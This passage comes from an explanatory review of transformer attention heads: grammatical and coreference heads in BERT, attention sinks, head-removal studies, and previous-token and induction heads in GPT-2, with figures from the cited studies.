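The probe has two adjustable numbers per head, one for each direction of attention, for a total of 288. It found the right parent for 61% of words. A second probe also used GloVe vectors, ready-made numerical representations of words, to weight each head differently for each pair of words. For "the" and "cat", for example, it could give the most weight to the determiner head, 8-11. This probe found the right parent for 77% of words.

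Attention accounts for only part of the 77%. A small network that used the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention weights, reached 58%. But the second probe fell to 30% when the attention came from a BERT with random weights except for its word and position vectors. Training therefore puts a good deal of grammatical information into the attention patterns. However, the probes learned from labelled parses how to combine the heads, so their success doesn't show that BERT's later layers combine them in a similar way.

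Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, looked for both specialist and generalist heads in two larger models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which each have 24 layers of 16 heads. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text. The test sentences came from a different collection, with labels that follow Universal Dependencies, a scheme meant to work across languages.

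To find specialists, they linked each word to the word it attends to most, much as Clark's team had done, but counted a link as correct in either direction. The results for the best head on each relation include an untrained BERT-large with random weights:

| Relation | BERT-large, uncased (%) | RoBERTa-large (%) | Best fixed offset (%) | Untrained BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
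| Determiner | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

RoBERTa's heads are strong and weak on largely the same relations as BERT-base's, but they score lower on all five. RoBERTa still outperforms BERT on a wide range of language tasks, so a model can evidently get better at using language while its individual heads follow grammatical relations less closely.

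Htut's team also trained BERT further to judge whether sentences are acceptable and, in a second task, whether one sentence follows from another. The first task changed little. After the second, the best head's score for adverbial clauses rose from 26.6% to 34.5%, while the best head's score for direct objects fell from 86.4% to 83.0%. The best head for a relation may not be the same one before and after the training.

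Htut and colleagues looked for a generalist head, one that follows all grammatical relations, by building a complete parse from each head's attention. Linking each word separately to the word it attends to most can produce loops or disconnected pieces, so they used an algorithm that finds the tree with the greatest total attention. They also gave the algorithm the correct root, the one word with no parent. Most of the trained models' trees were slightly better than the tree made by linking each word to its neighbour, but that baseline was not given the root. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads for some relations but no generalist. For multilingual BERT, *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* reports that single heads yield full trees with above-baseline accuracy.

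Combining several heads for each grammatical relation works better than using one. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, averaged up to four heads for each relation and direction and built trees from the results. They trained no parser and used labelled sentences only to choose the heads. Using 48 of BERT-base's heads, their method assigned the right parent to 52.0% of words, compared with 37.4% using one head per relation and direction and 35.5% using the neighbour rule.

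### Linking words that refer to the same thing

Coreference is harder than most grammatical relations because the linked words are often far apart. In "The mayor arrived late, and she apologised", a system has to link "she" to "the mayor". Clark and colleagues tested whether the main word of each such phrase attends most to the main word of an earlier phrase for the same thing. Head 5-4 did best:

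| Method | All (%) | Pronouns (%) | Names (%) | Other noun phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier phrase | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The rule-based system looks first for an exact match, then for a matching main word, then for agreement in number, gender and person. Head 5-4 comes within four points of it overall and within two on ordinary noun phrases. On those phrases, the head scores 18 points higher than matching the main word alone, and Clark's team suggest that it can match synonyms. A neural network built for coreference scored 83%, but it used full documents and found the phrases differently. For BERT, the team cut documents to 128 tokens, which leaves out the longest links.

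### GPT-2's attention and grammar

Each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so GPT-2 could not contain an exact copy of BERT's determiner head, which attends from "the" to a later noun. It could contain a head like BERT's 8-10, which attends from direct objects to their verbs, because English objects usually follow their verbs.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how far the attention of GPT-2 small aligns with grammar in general. They took 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, labelled them with an automatic parser, and computed for each head

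alignment = attention between grammatically linked tokens ÷ total attention

They excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, which many heads attend to by default. Alignment was highest in layers 2 to 4, counting from zero. They call these the middle layers, though these layers are rather early in a twelve-layer model.

Much of this peak may arise because nearby tokens are more likely to be grammatically linked. The head with the highest alignment, L4H11, attends to the previous token almost regardless of what the sentence contains. Its alignment is 0.42, which matches the 42% chance that adjacent tokens in these sentences are grammatically linked. That chance falls to 7% for tokens five positions apart and 2% for those ten apart. Across all heads, alignment correlated at −0.73 with the average distance a head attends over, and layers 2 to 4 also have the shortest average distance.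 Vig and Belinkov compared each layer with the share of all token pairs that are linked, which doesn't account for distance. Their result therefore doesn't show that GPT-2's middle layers follow grammatical relations more than the other layers do.

The other results depend less on distance. For 13 of 16 parts of speech, at least one head gives that part of speech more than twice the average share of attention across heads. L9H0, for instance, gives nouns 43% of its attention, compared with a mean of 21%. The five heads that attend most to determiners are all in the first four layers, and the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three.

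Vig and Belinkov also looked at the sentences that produced the largest single attention weight in each head. In L11H10, the end of a long noun phrase attends to its main noun. For example, in a phrase about the "prospects" of help in a war with Germany, "Germany" attends to "prospects". This would help GPT-2 predict the next word, since "prospects" is the subject of the verb that follows. These are each head's most extreme examples, though, and most heads responded to several kinds of pattern.

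*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) tested whether such specialisation depends on grammar in the training text by training GPT-2 small from scratch on normal English and on altered versions of it. With normal English, a few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the attention to function words such as "the", "of" and "is". One altered version kept the positions of function words but shuffled which one appeared in each position. With this version, attention to function words was spread over many more heads. This suggests that the concentration depends on function words reliably marking grammatical structure, and not just on their being common.

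Yang and colleagues then blocked all attention to and from function words. The model trained on normal English became less accurate at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although the effect varied between training runs. The blocking affected every head at once, so it doesn't show whether the specialised heads were responsible.

### Does head 8-10 represent direct objects?

NACLO told its contestants that head 8-10 appears to have learned to connect verbs to their objects. The 2025 review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* describes heads that specialise in syntactic relations as "amply shown". The accuracy figures support this if it means that the heads' attention follows the relations. They don't by themselves show that a head represents the relation itself, so that it treats "cake" in "ate the cake" differently because "cake"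 is an object.

Luck can't explain 8-10's margin of 47 points, although its selection as the best of many candidates is a reason for doubt. Clark's team had 288 scores to choose from for each relation (144 heads in two directions), and they don't mention choosing heads on one set of sentences and testing them on another. But if all 288 scores had a true accuracy of 40% and the test contained 1,000 objects, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the highest score would be around 44% or 45%. In the untrained BERT-large, the best of 384 heads reached only 12.9%.

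Limisiewicz and colleagues chose heads using 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament and tested them on different text. The best single head for objects found the verb 84.9% of the time, against 39.2% for the best fixed offset. One of their object heads, layer 7, head 9, is probably the same head as Clark's 8-10, numbered from zero. Luck and selection matter more for the relations at the bottom of the table, such as noun compounds, where a margin of 0.2 points is no evidence that a head follows grammar.

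The choice of labels also affects some of the scores. In "the dog's bone", the standard labels make "dog" the dependent of "bone", but in head 7-6 the "'s" attends to "bone". Clark and colleagues counted such cases as correct in their 80.5% score for possessives. Limisiewicz's team changed the standard labels to fit BERT better, for example by making "is" the root of "cat is an animal". This raised their score for finding subjects from 70.1% to 76.0%. The same changes lowered the score of the combined direct-object heads only slightly, from 90.8% to 89.3%, and the object results are similar under two labelling schemes and on different kinds of text.

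Heads in two sizes of BERT get about 85% on direct objects, while no fixed offset gets much above 40%. This is strong evidence that the heads do more than attend to a word at a fixed distance, but it does not show that they recognise objects. A head in which every noun attends to the nearest earlier verb would also score very well, and it would only have to recognise nouns and verbs. In "She slept in the garden", for example, "garden" would attend to "slept", although it is not the object of "slept".

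The scoring method can't detect this error because it checks only words labelled as objects. Clark's observation that non-nouns mostly attend to [SEP] shows that head 8-10 is selective about words, but not how it treats nouns in other roles. Two kinds of sentence would help to test whether it is a true object head. In "She slept in the garden", such a head should not link "garden" to the verb, though the score for direct objects would be the same if it did. In "the cake that she ate", it should link "cake" to the later verb.

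There is some evidence that object heads also follow other relations. In multilingual BERT, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that at least one head served for both objects and nouns that modify other nouns in all nine languages they tested, and they saw similar overlaps in English BERT. They also found that the object relation is split between heads. Layer 7, head 9 covers verbs and objects that are close together, and a head in layer 3 covers pairs that are further apart.

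Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, ran a test of this kind for subjects. In "the cat near the dogs does sleep", the verb should attend to "cat" rather than the distractor "dogs". Their confusion score is −log₂ of the subject's share of the attention that the two nouns receive, so 0 is perfect and 1 means an even split. BERT-base averaged 0.93 on such sentences, which corresponds to giving the subject about 52%. The score improved to 0.81 when the distractor was inside a relative clause, as in "the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep". Attention was therefore only slightly sensitive to grammatical structure. However, these scores are averages over all the heads, so an individual head could still make the distinction well.

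None of these measurements on BERT involved changing a head's output, so they can't show whether BERT uses the links. Rogers and colleagues mention BERT heads that seem to encode semantic relations but may be removable without harm. Clark and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wanted to know what the model had learned, and they considered a head that learns a grammatical relation an important finding even if a particular task doesn't always use it. That aim is reasonable, but it leaves the attention pattern as the only evidence, so the choice of rival explanations to consider matters more.

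Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, ran a causal test of a related question, mainly on Pythia 1B, which predicts the next word as GPT-2 does. After "The man knows who the teacher liked", the sentence can end, because "who" is already the object of "liked". After "The man knows that the teacher liked", the verb still needs an object, such as "her". Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching to swap the outputs of individual heads between such pairs and measured how much the prediction changed.

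A few heads in the middle layers had most of the effect at the verb, especially 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2. Mostly the same heads mattered in seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the man that the boss scared". Patching gave a different result on a control task about capital cities. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the components they had found, the model also became better at judging which sentences are acceptable. These heads carry information from "who" to the verb, whereas 8-10 carries it from the verb to the object, but they are evidence that individual heads can affect whether a model expects an object. The result did not extend to words such as "any", which normally need a negative, a question or a similar context. For these words, the important heads differed from one construction to another.

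## Heads that attend to separators or the first token, and heads that can be removed

Much of the attention in BERT and GPT-2 has no obvious connection with grammar. In BERT's middle layers, most attention goes to [SEP], the token that marks the end of each passage. In GPT-2, most attention goes to the first token of the text. A head that attends mainly to a token with no useful content may do very little, and the model might work without it.

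### BERT's attention to [SEP]

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia text, most of them 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. If attention were spread evenly, the two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token segment would together receive about 1.6%. Heads in the early layers attend more to [CLS], and heads in the last layers attend more to full stops and commas. The uncased version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, has a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

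[SEP] gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against one possible explanation for why heads attend to [SEP], which is that it gathers information about the whole passage for other heads to read. If it did, heads should attend from [SEP] to many words in the passage.

Clark's team preferred the explanation that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply to the current word. Attending there would be a "no-op", an operation that changes nothing. Head 8-10 fits this explanation because it links objects to their verbs, and most words other than nouns attend to [SEP].

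They also calculated how much BERT's error in predicting masked words would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, this gradient is very small for [SEP], so slightly more or less attention to [SEP] makes almost no difference to the error. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of removing that attention entirely, because the softmax would then move a large amount of weight to other tokens.

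Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested the no-op explanation more directly by measuring how much each token contributes to a head's output:

contribution of token j to token i = Aᵢⱼ × ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Here f(xⱼ) is the vector the head would output if it gave token j all of its attention, and ‖f(xⱼ)‖ is its length. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.60 and a noun a weight of 0.10, and their vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4. [SEP] contributes 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the noun contributes 0.10 × 4 = 0.40, so the noun contributes more even though its weight is a sixth as large.

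On Clark's Wikipedia data, [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation generally contributed little, even though their attention weights were large. For [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the more attention it received, the shorter its vector tended to be. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for other tokens.

This supports the no-op explanation and helps explain why Clark's gradients are small. A small change in an attention weight changes the head's output in proportion to the length of f(xⱼ), so a short vector tends to produce a small gradient. The two results are therefore not fully independent evidence for the no-op explanation.

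Vector length also affects how much ordinary words contribute. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency and found that rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors.

### GPT-2's attention to the first token

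Vig and Belinkov reported in 2019 that GPT-2 small directs 57% of its attention to the first token on average, and that some heads direct over 97% of theirs to it. Heads in the initial layers attend to it much less. They called attention to the first token "null attention" because other tokens seemed to attend there by default when nothing relevant was available. Researchers now usually call such a token an attention sink.

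Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common sinks are in models that predict the next token. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average in 64-token inputs. The table gives the percentage of heads that met this threshold:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
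|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |

The sinks mostly remain when the text is meaningless, so they don't depend on what the first word means. They disappear in the LLaMA and Mistral models when every token is the same. Those models use position only when comparing queries with keys, so identical tokens have identical residual streams and the first one no longer stands out. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so its first token still stands out.

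Gu's team found sinks even in Pythia-14M, a model about a ninth the size of GPT-2 small. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists reports of sinks in BERT, RoBERTa, image models and models that combine text with images.

### Why softmax encourages sinks

Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head still produces output when every token has a low score. If a head can attend to ten tokens and scores each −20, each still gets a weight of 0.1, and the head outputs the average of their value vectors. But if one token has a value vector near zero and scores 5 points higher than the rest, its weight rises to 0.94. The other nine share the remaining 0.06, so the head outputs very little.

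To test this explanation, Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models in which each head could also attend to an extra key whose value was fixed at zero. Sinks on the first token disappeared, and 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key instead. Prediction error was almost unchanged (3.72, compared with 3.73 without the extra key). When the team gave the extra key a large fixed value, most of its sinks disappeared and sinks returned to the first token. The heads therefore used the extra key as a sink only when attending to it added little to their output.

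They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which converts each score into a weight separately. The weights need not sum to 1, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. The share of heads with sinks fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, again with little change in prediction error. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, the share was 30.2%. In models with a billion parameters, sigmoid without rescaling reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, and prediction error rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

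*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the second token through the current one when it reaches a marked "trigger" token, and output zero everywhere else. The first token, which the average leaves out, carries no content.

If a one-layer model gives an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero, its OV circuit must map almost any content to nearly zero to keep the output small, because the token's content can vary. But the model then cannot output that content when the trigger appears. As the error approaches zero, attention on the first token must therefore approach 1 at every position other than the trigger. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some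 non-trigger position. ReLU attention, which gives negative scores zero weight, can solve the task perfectly without attending to the first token.

The task is artificial, but some real heads behave similarly. Ran-Milo points to a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

Sinks may also arise when a task does not need them. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analysed a simplified attention head during training. If one token's value is slightly more useful than the average, training raises that token's score. The token then gets more weight, so its value improves faster, which raises the score further. The paper proved that in a classification task the weights eventually concentrate on a single token, even though spreading them out would work equally well. In regression,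 the weights concentrated only partially.

Varre and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models and found that attention was much more concentrated in the one using softmax than in the one using sigmoid. Their theory explains this concentration better than it explains why sinks contribute so little. In their simplified head, the attended token supplies the whole output, but Gu's team found that the first token's values in LLaMA3-8B are much smaller than those of other tokens. The no-op account explains the small values, and both processes could operate during training.

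### How GPT-2 small produces its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2 small to particular weights in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. Each head in GPT-2 adds a fixed learned vector, called a query bias, to every query. Part of a token's attention score therefore comes from multiplying its key by this bias, and that part does not depend on which token is attending.

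GPT-2 adds the vector for position 1 to the first token's vector. The feed-forward network in the first layer then produces extremely large values in three of the 768 components of the residual stream at that position. In most later layers, the key weights turn these values into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, so the first position gets a high attention score from almost every token.

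The team tested this account by changing one part of the model at a time and measuring attention to the first position. They used 300 pieces of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long, and averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11, counting from one:

| Change to GPT-2 small | Average attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
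| Replace the vector for position 1 with the one for position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Remove the key weights for the three large components | 0.367 |
| Remove the key weights for three random components | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the first token's position and hardly at all on which token it is. The query biases are important, but removing them leaves nearly half of the attention in place, so something else must also contribute. The result of skipping every feed-forward network is harder to interpret than the others because doing so disrupts the whole model.

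The same mechanism cannot explain first-token attention sinks in every model. As Ran-Milo and colleagues point out, many models with sinks have no query biases, and sinks also occur in transformers without feed-forward networks and in others without position vectors.

### Removing heads from trained models

Three studies in 2019 tested how much models depend on their heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads by zero ablation, without retraining, from a BERT-base model trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another and from an English-to-French translation transformer.

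The translation model has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the French one. When the encoder's 96 heads were removed one at a time, only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed individually with little effect on accuracy.

Michel's team then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In BERT, accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But the translation model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, fell 13.56 points from its normal 36.05 when the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder had only one head.

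Removing heads from the whole model at once had a larger effect. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how much a small change in each head's output would affect the model's error, and removed the lowest-ranked first. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable loss. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more, so many heads that can be removed individually cannot all be removed together.

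A head's importance was partly consistent across texts. When the team repeated the single-head removals on data from different sources, the effects on the two datasets correlated at above 0.5 in both models.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed a much larger share of heads from the encoder of an English–Russian translation model. They gave each head an adjustable gate, as Nam and colleagues later did, and trained the model further with a penalty for keeping gates open. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU points. On film and television subtitles, a model with four encoder heads lost 0.25 points.

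Before removing any heads, Voita's team identified some that usually attend to a neighbouring word, some that follow a grammatical relation, and one that attends to the rarest words in a sentence. The heads that attend to neighbours or follow grammatical relations were removed last. With 17 heads left, the model still had heads with every role the team had identified.

This suggests that these roles are useful for translation, but it doesn't show that the 38 removed heads had contributed nothing. The encoder's weights continued to change as the gates closed, so the remaining heads could learn some of the removed heads' functions. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder couldn't learn to compensate too. Michel's team did no retraining, which may be one reason they could remove fewer heads.

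### Two BERT heads that follow semantic frames

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT depends on heads that seem to follow meaning. They used sentences from FrameNet, a database that labels the participants in different kinds of situation, called frames. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, "agitated" introduces a frame about emotion, and "he" is the person who feels it.

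Kovaleva's team measured the attention between such words for each of BERT-base's 144 heads, using 473 short sentences and leaving out pairs of neighbouring words. Two heads stood out, with average scores of 0.201 and 0.209. Both scores were above the 99th percentile, but one or two of 144 heads would normally be above it whatever the heads were doing. The team called the result "limited evidence" that some heads specialise in these relations.

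They then took versions of BERT trained further on language-understanding tasks and disabled one head at a time by making it attend equally to every token, rather than by setting its output to zero. Disabling either of the two frame heads did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks.

Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that BERT does not rely on this semantic information after further training. As with the hypothetical head H, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that on these tasks the model doesn't need either head's attention pattern when the other head is intact. A disabled head also outputs an average of all the tokens' values, which could still contain some of the same information.

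Two other heads, in layers 2 and 4, mattered more, both for rating how similar two sentences are and for deciding whether one follows from the other. They attend strongly to words that appear in both sentences, which is useful for comparing the sentences.

Disabling some heads improved performance, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. That is only about nine more correct answers, because RTE's validation set has 277 examples. The largest gains are also partly due to chance, since the team tried every head and layer on each task.

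### Why a removable head may still be doing something

Whether a head is removable can depend on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to various tokens in computer code but concentrates its attention on a sink token in Wikipedia articles. Zero-ablating this head does not change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, so a researcher who tested only Wikipedia would conclude that the head does nothing.

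In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore chose which heads to remove separately for each input. They studied 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads. For each method, they applied zero ablation to the selected heads and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

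On average, 12.2% of heads could be removed while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of the original. This figure is slightly optimistic because it uses the best method for each model, excluding selection by attention to the first token. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token identified only 4.6%. The most reliable method was usually to compare the size of a head's output with the average for its layer.

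Attention to the first token was an especially poor way to identify removable heads in the OLMo-2 models. In the base version, the team could remove only 0.4% of heads by this method, compared with 8.3% using the size of the output. A head can give much of its attention to a sink and still output important information from other tokens. It can also attend to many tokens but output almost nothing, because their value vectors are small.

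The 12.2% reported by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues is an average across inputs, and the heads removed for one question may be active on another, so the result does not show that 12% of heads are useless for every input.

The number of removable heads may also depend on the attention formula. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studied softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head's weights can sum to less than 1. In a simplified model, ordinary softmax forced heads that did not attend to the relevant token to attend to irrelevant ones. Softmax-1 allowed such heads to reduce all their weights, and the trained model relied more strongly on each head it needed.

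## Previous-token heads and induction heads

If the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's score as the prediction for what comes next. If the current token is new, the head attends to the first token in the text and, as Elhage and colleagues put it, does nothing, much like the BERT heads that attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply.

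Elhage's team found the first induction heads in 2021, in small two-layer attention-only transformers. GPT-2 small has several in layers 5 to 7. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and researchers can trace the information from one to the other.

### Copying a word, step by step

Take the text "red fox ran red" and treat each word as one token. If the pattern repeats, the next word is "fox".

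The previous-token head acts first. At every position it attends to the token just before and writes a record of that token into the residual stream:

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | Nothing useful |
| 2 | fox | "preceded by *red*" |
| 3 | ran | "preceded by *fox*" |
| 4 | red | "preceded by *ran*" |

The record is a vector stored in a different part of the residual stream from the token's own identity. Position 2 therefore holds both "fox" and "preceded by *red*", and a later head can read either one.

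In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from the current token, "red", and its keys from the records. Only the key at position 2 matches. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the weight on "fox" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4, or 0.98. The head's OV circuit then copies the identity of the attended token, which raises the logit of "fox". If the text continues with "fox", the same steps at position 5 raise the logit of "ran", so the head can repeat a long passage one token at a time.

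The identity of "fox" affects what the head copies but not the match, so the mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

The induction mechanism normally needs two layers because a head scores a position using only the residual streams at that position and the current one. In the first layer, the stream at "fox" holds no information about the preceding "red", so no head there can score "fox" based on the token before it.

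GPT-2 may also use a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism, for which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence. An earlier head at the second "red" attends to the first "red" and copies its position, 1, into the residual stream there. The induction head turns this into a query for position 2 and so attends to "fox". This mechanism needs no previous-token head, but it works only in models that, like GPT-2, add position vectors to the residual stream.

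Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a direct test of the two-step account in a comment published with Olsson's paper. Redwood's researchers trained two-layer attention-only transformers, replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised rule, and compared the resulting damage with that from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the previous token" avoided 99% of the damage from ablation. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, avoided about 65%. Allowing the rule to match two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

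### K-composition and the composition score

Elhage and colleagues call it composition when a later head reads what an earlier head wrote. The earlier head's output affects the later head's keys in K-composition, its queries in Q-composition, and its values in V-composition. The two-step mechanism uses K-composition, because the record "preceded by *red*" enters the key at "fox". Pointer arithmetic uses Q-composition.

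The formula for attention scores shows what K-composition does. Write W_QK for the later head's product W_Qᵀ W_K, and W_OV for the earlier head's product W_O W_V. Apart from the constant divisor, the later head scores position j from position i as xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ. If the earlier head attends only to the previous token, xⱼ includes the term W_OV xⱼ₋₁. One part of the score is therefore

xᵢᵀ (W_QK W_OV) xⱼ₋₁

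This compares the current token with the token before position j, which is exactly what induction requires. The composition score measures how large the product in brackets is, relative to the two matrices that make it up:

K-composition score = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

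Suppose the residual stream has two components, and an earlier head copies the first component of the previous token into the second component of the current one. If a later head's keys use only the second component, the score is 1. If they use only the first, the score is 0, because the keys contain nothing the earlier head wrote. If they use both equally, the score is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

A score of 0.71 would be unremarkable in this toy model but enormous in GPT-2. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves that the squared score averages exactly 1/d when the two heads' directions are randomly oriented in a residual stream with d components. For d = 2 this corresponds to a score of about 0.71, and for GPT-2 small's 768 components to about 0.036. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the 2022 study of name mover heads.)

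Researchers can calculate composition scores from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. A high score therefore shows only that one head could read from another. Errors in the scores are also hard to notice. Elhage and colleagues corrected their diagram of composition scores in a two-layer model because of a bug in a software library they had written to speed up matrix calculations.

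### Finding induction heads with random tokens

The usual test for induction heads is a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. Grammar and common phrases cannot help the model predict random tokens, so if it predicts the copy accurately, it must be using the original sequence.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by their copies, r′₁ to r′₅₀. At each copied token, an induction head should attend to the token that came next the first time. The induction score is the average weight it puts there:

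induction score = average over i of A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

If a sequence starting "lamp seven blue" is repeated, the induction score includes the attention weights from the second "lamp" to the first "seven" and from the second "seven" to the first "blue". A perfect induction head scores 1. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 1,000 random sequences.

The induction score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that should come next and raises that token's logit. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right token but lowered its logit, as two GPT-2 heads do with names.

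Wang ranked GPT-2 small's heads by their induction attention on repeated blocks of 128 random tokens. The top five were L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. Five is a convenient cut-off, since no sharp line separates induction heads from the rest.

The previous-token head is L4H11, which Vig and Belinkov noticed in 2019. Of all the earlier heads, it has the highest K-composition score with each of the five induction heads. The weights are therefore consistent with the pairing that the two-step mechanism predicts, but they don't rule out that the five heads could also use pointer arithmetic.

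### Two induction heads in layer 5

L5H1 and L5H5 both score highly on repeated random tokens, but researchers found in 2024 that they respond to different amounts of repetition.

In the text "Mr Smith said … Mrs Smith left … Mr Smith", a head that matches only the current token finds two earlier cases of "Smith", one followed by "said" and the other by "left". A head that matches the last two tokens finds only the earlier "Mr Smith", which is followed by "said". Researchers call this second kind of matching long-prefix induction.

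The researchers first tested the two heads on random tokens, varying how many tokens matched. Both heads attended more to the correct token as the match grew longer, but L5H1's score jumped when the match reached two tokens, whereas L5H5's rose more gradually. Direct logit attribution showed that L5H1 added much more to the correct token's logit once two or more tokens matched, while L5H5's contribution stayed roughly constant.

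They then looked at ordinary text, leaving out cases where the heads attended mainly to the start. L5H1 attended mostly to tokens that followed a long match, and L5H5 mostly to tokens that followed a single matching token. They also took examples of long matches from this text and changed the earlier tokens so that only one still matched. L5H1's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still about 0.45.

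This last result is the strongest because the researchers changed only the length of the match. It shows what each head responds to, but not how much GPT-2 gains from having both. Measuring that would require ablating each head on short and long matches.

The two-step mechanism extends to longer matches. Elhage and colleagues found that some two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. They suggest that this head gives later heads a second earlier token to match. A position could then record that the previous token was *Smith* and the one before it was *Mr*, and an induction head could attend to that position only when both match.

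### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They analysed 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the loss falls by 0.4 nats, from 3.0 at token 50 to 2.6 at token 500, the model on average gives the correct token about e⁰·⁴, or 1.5, times as much probability at the later position.

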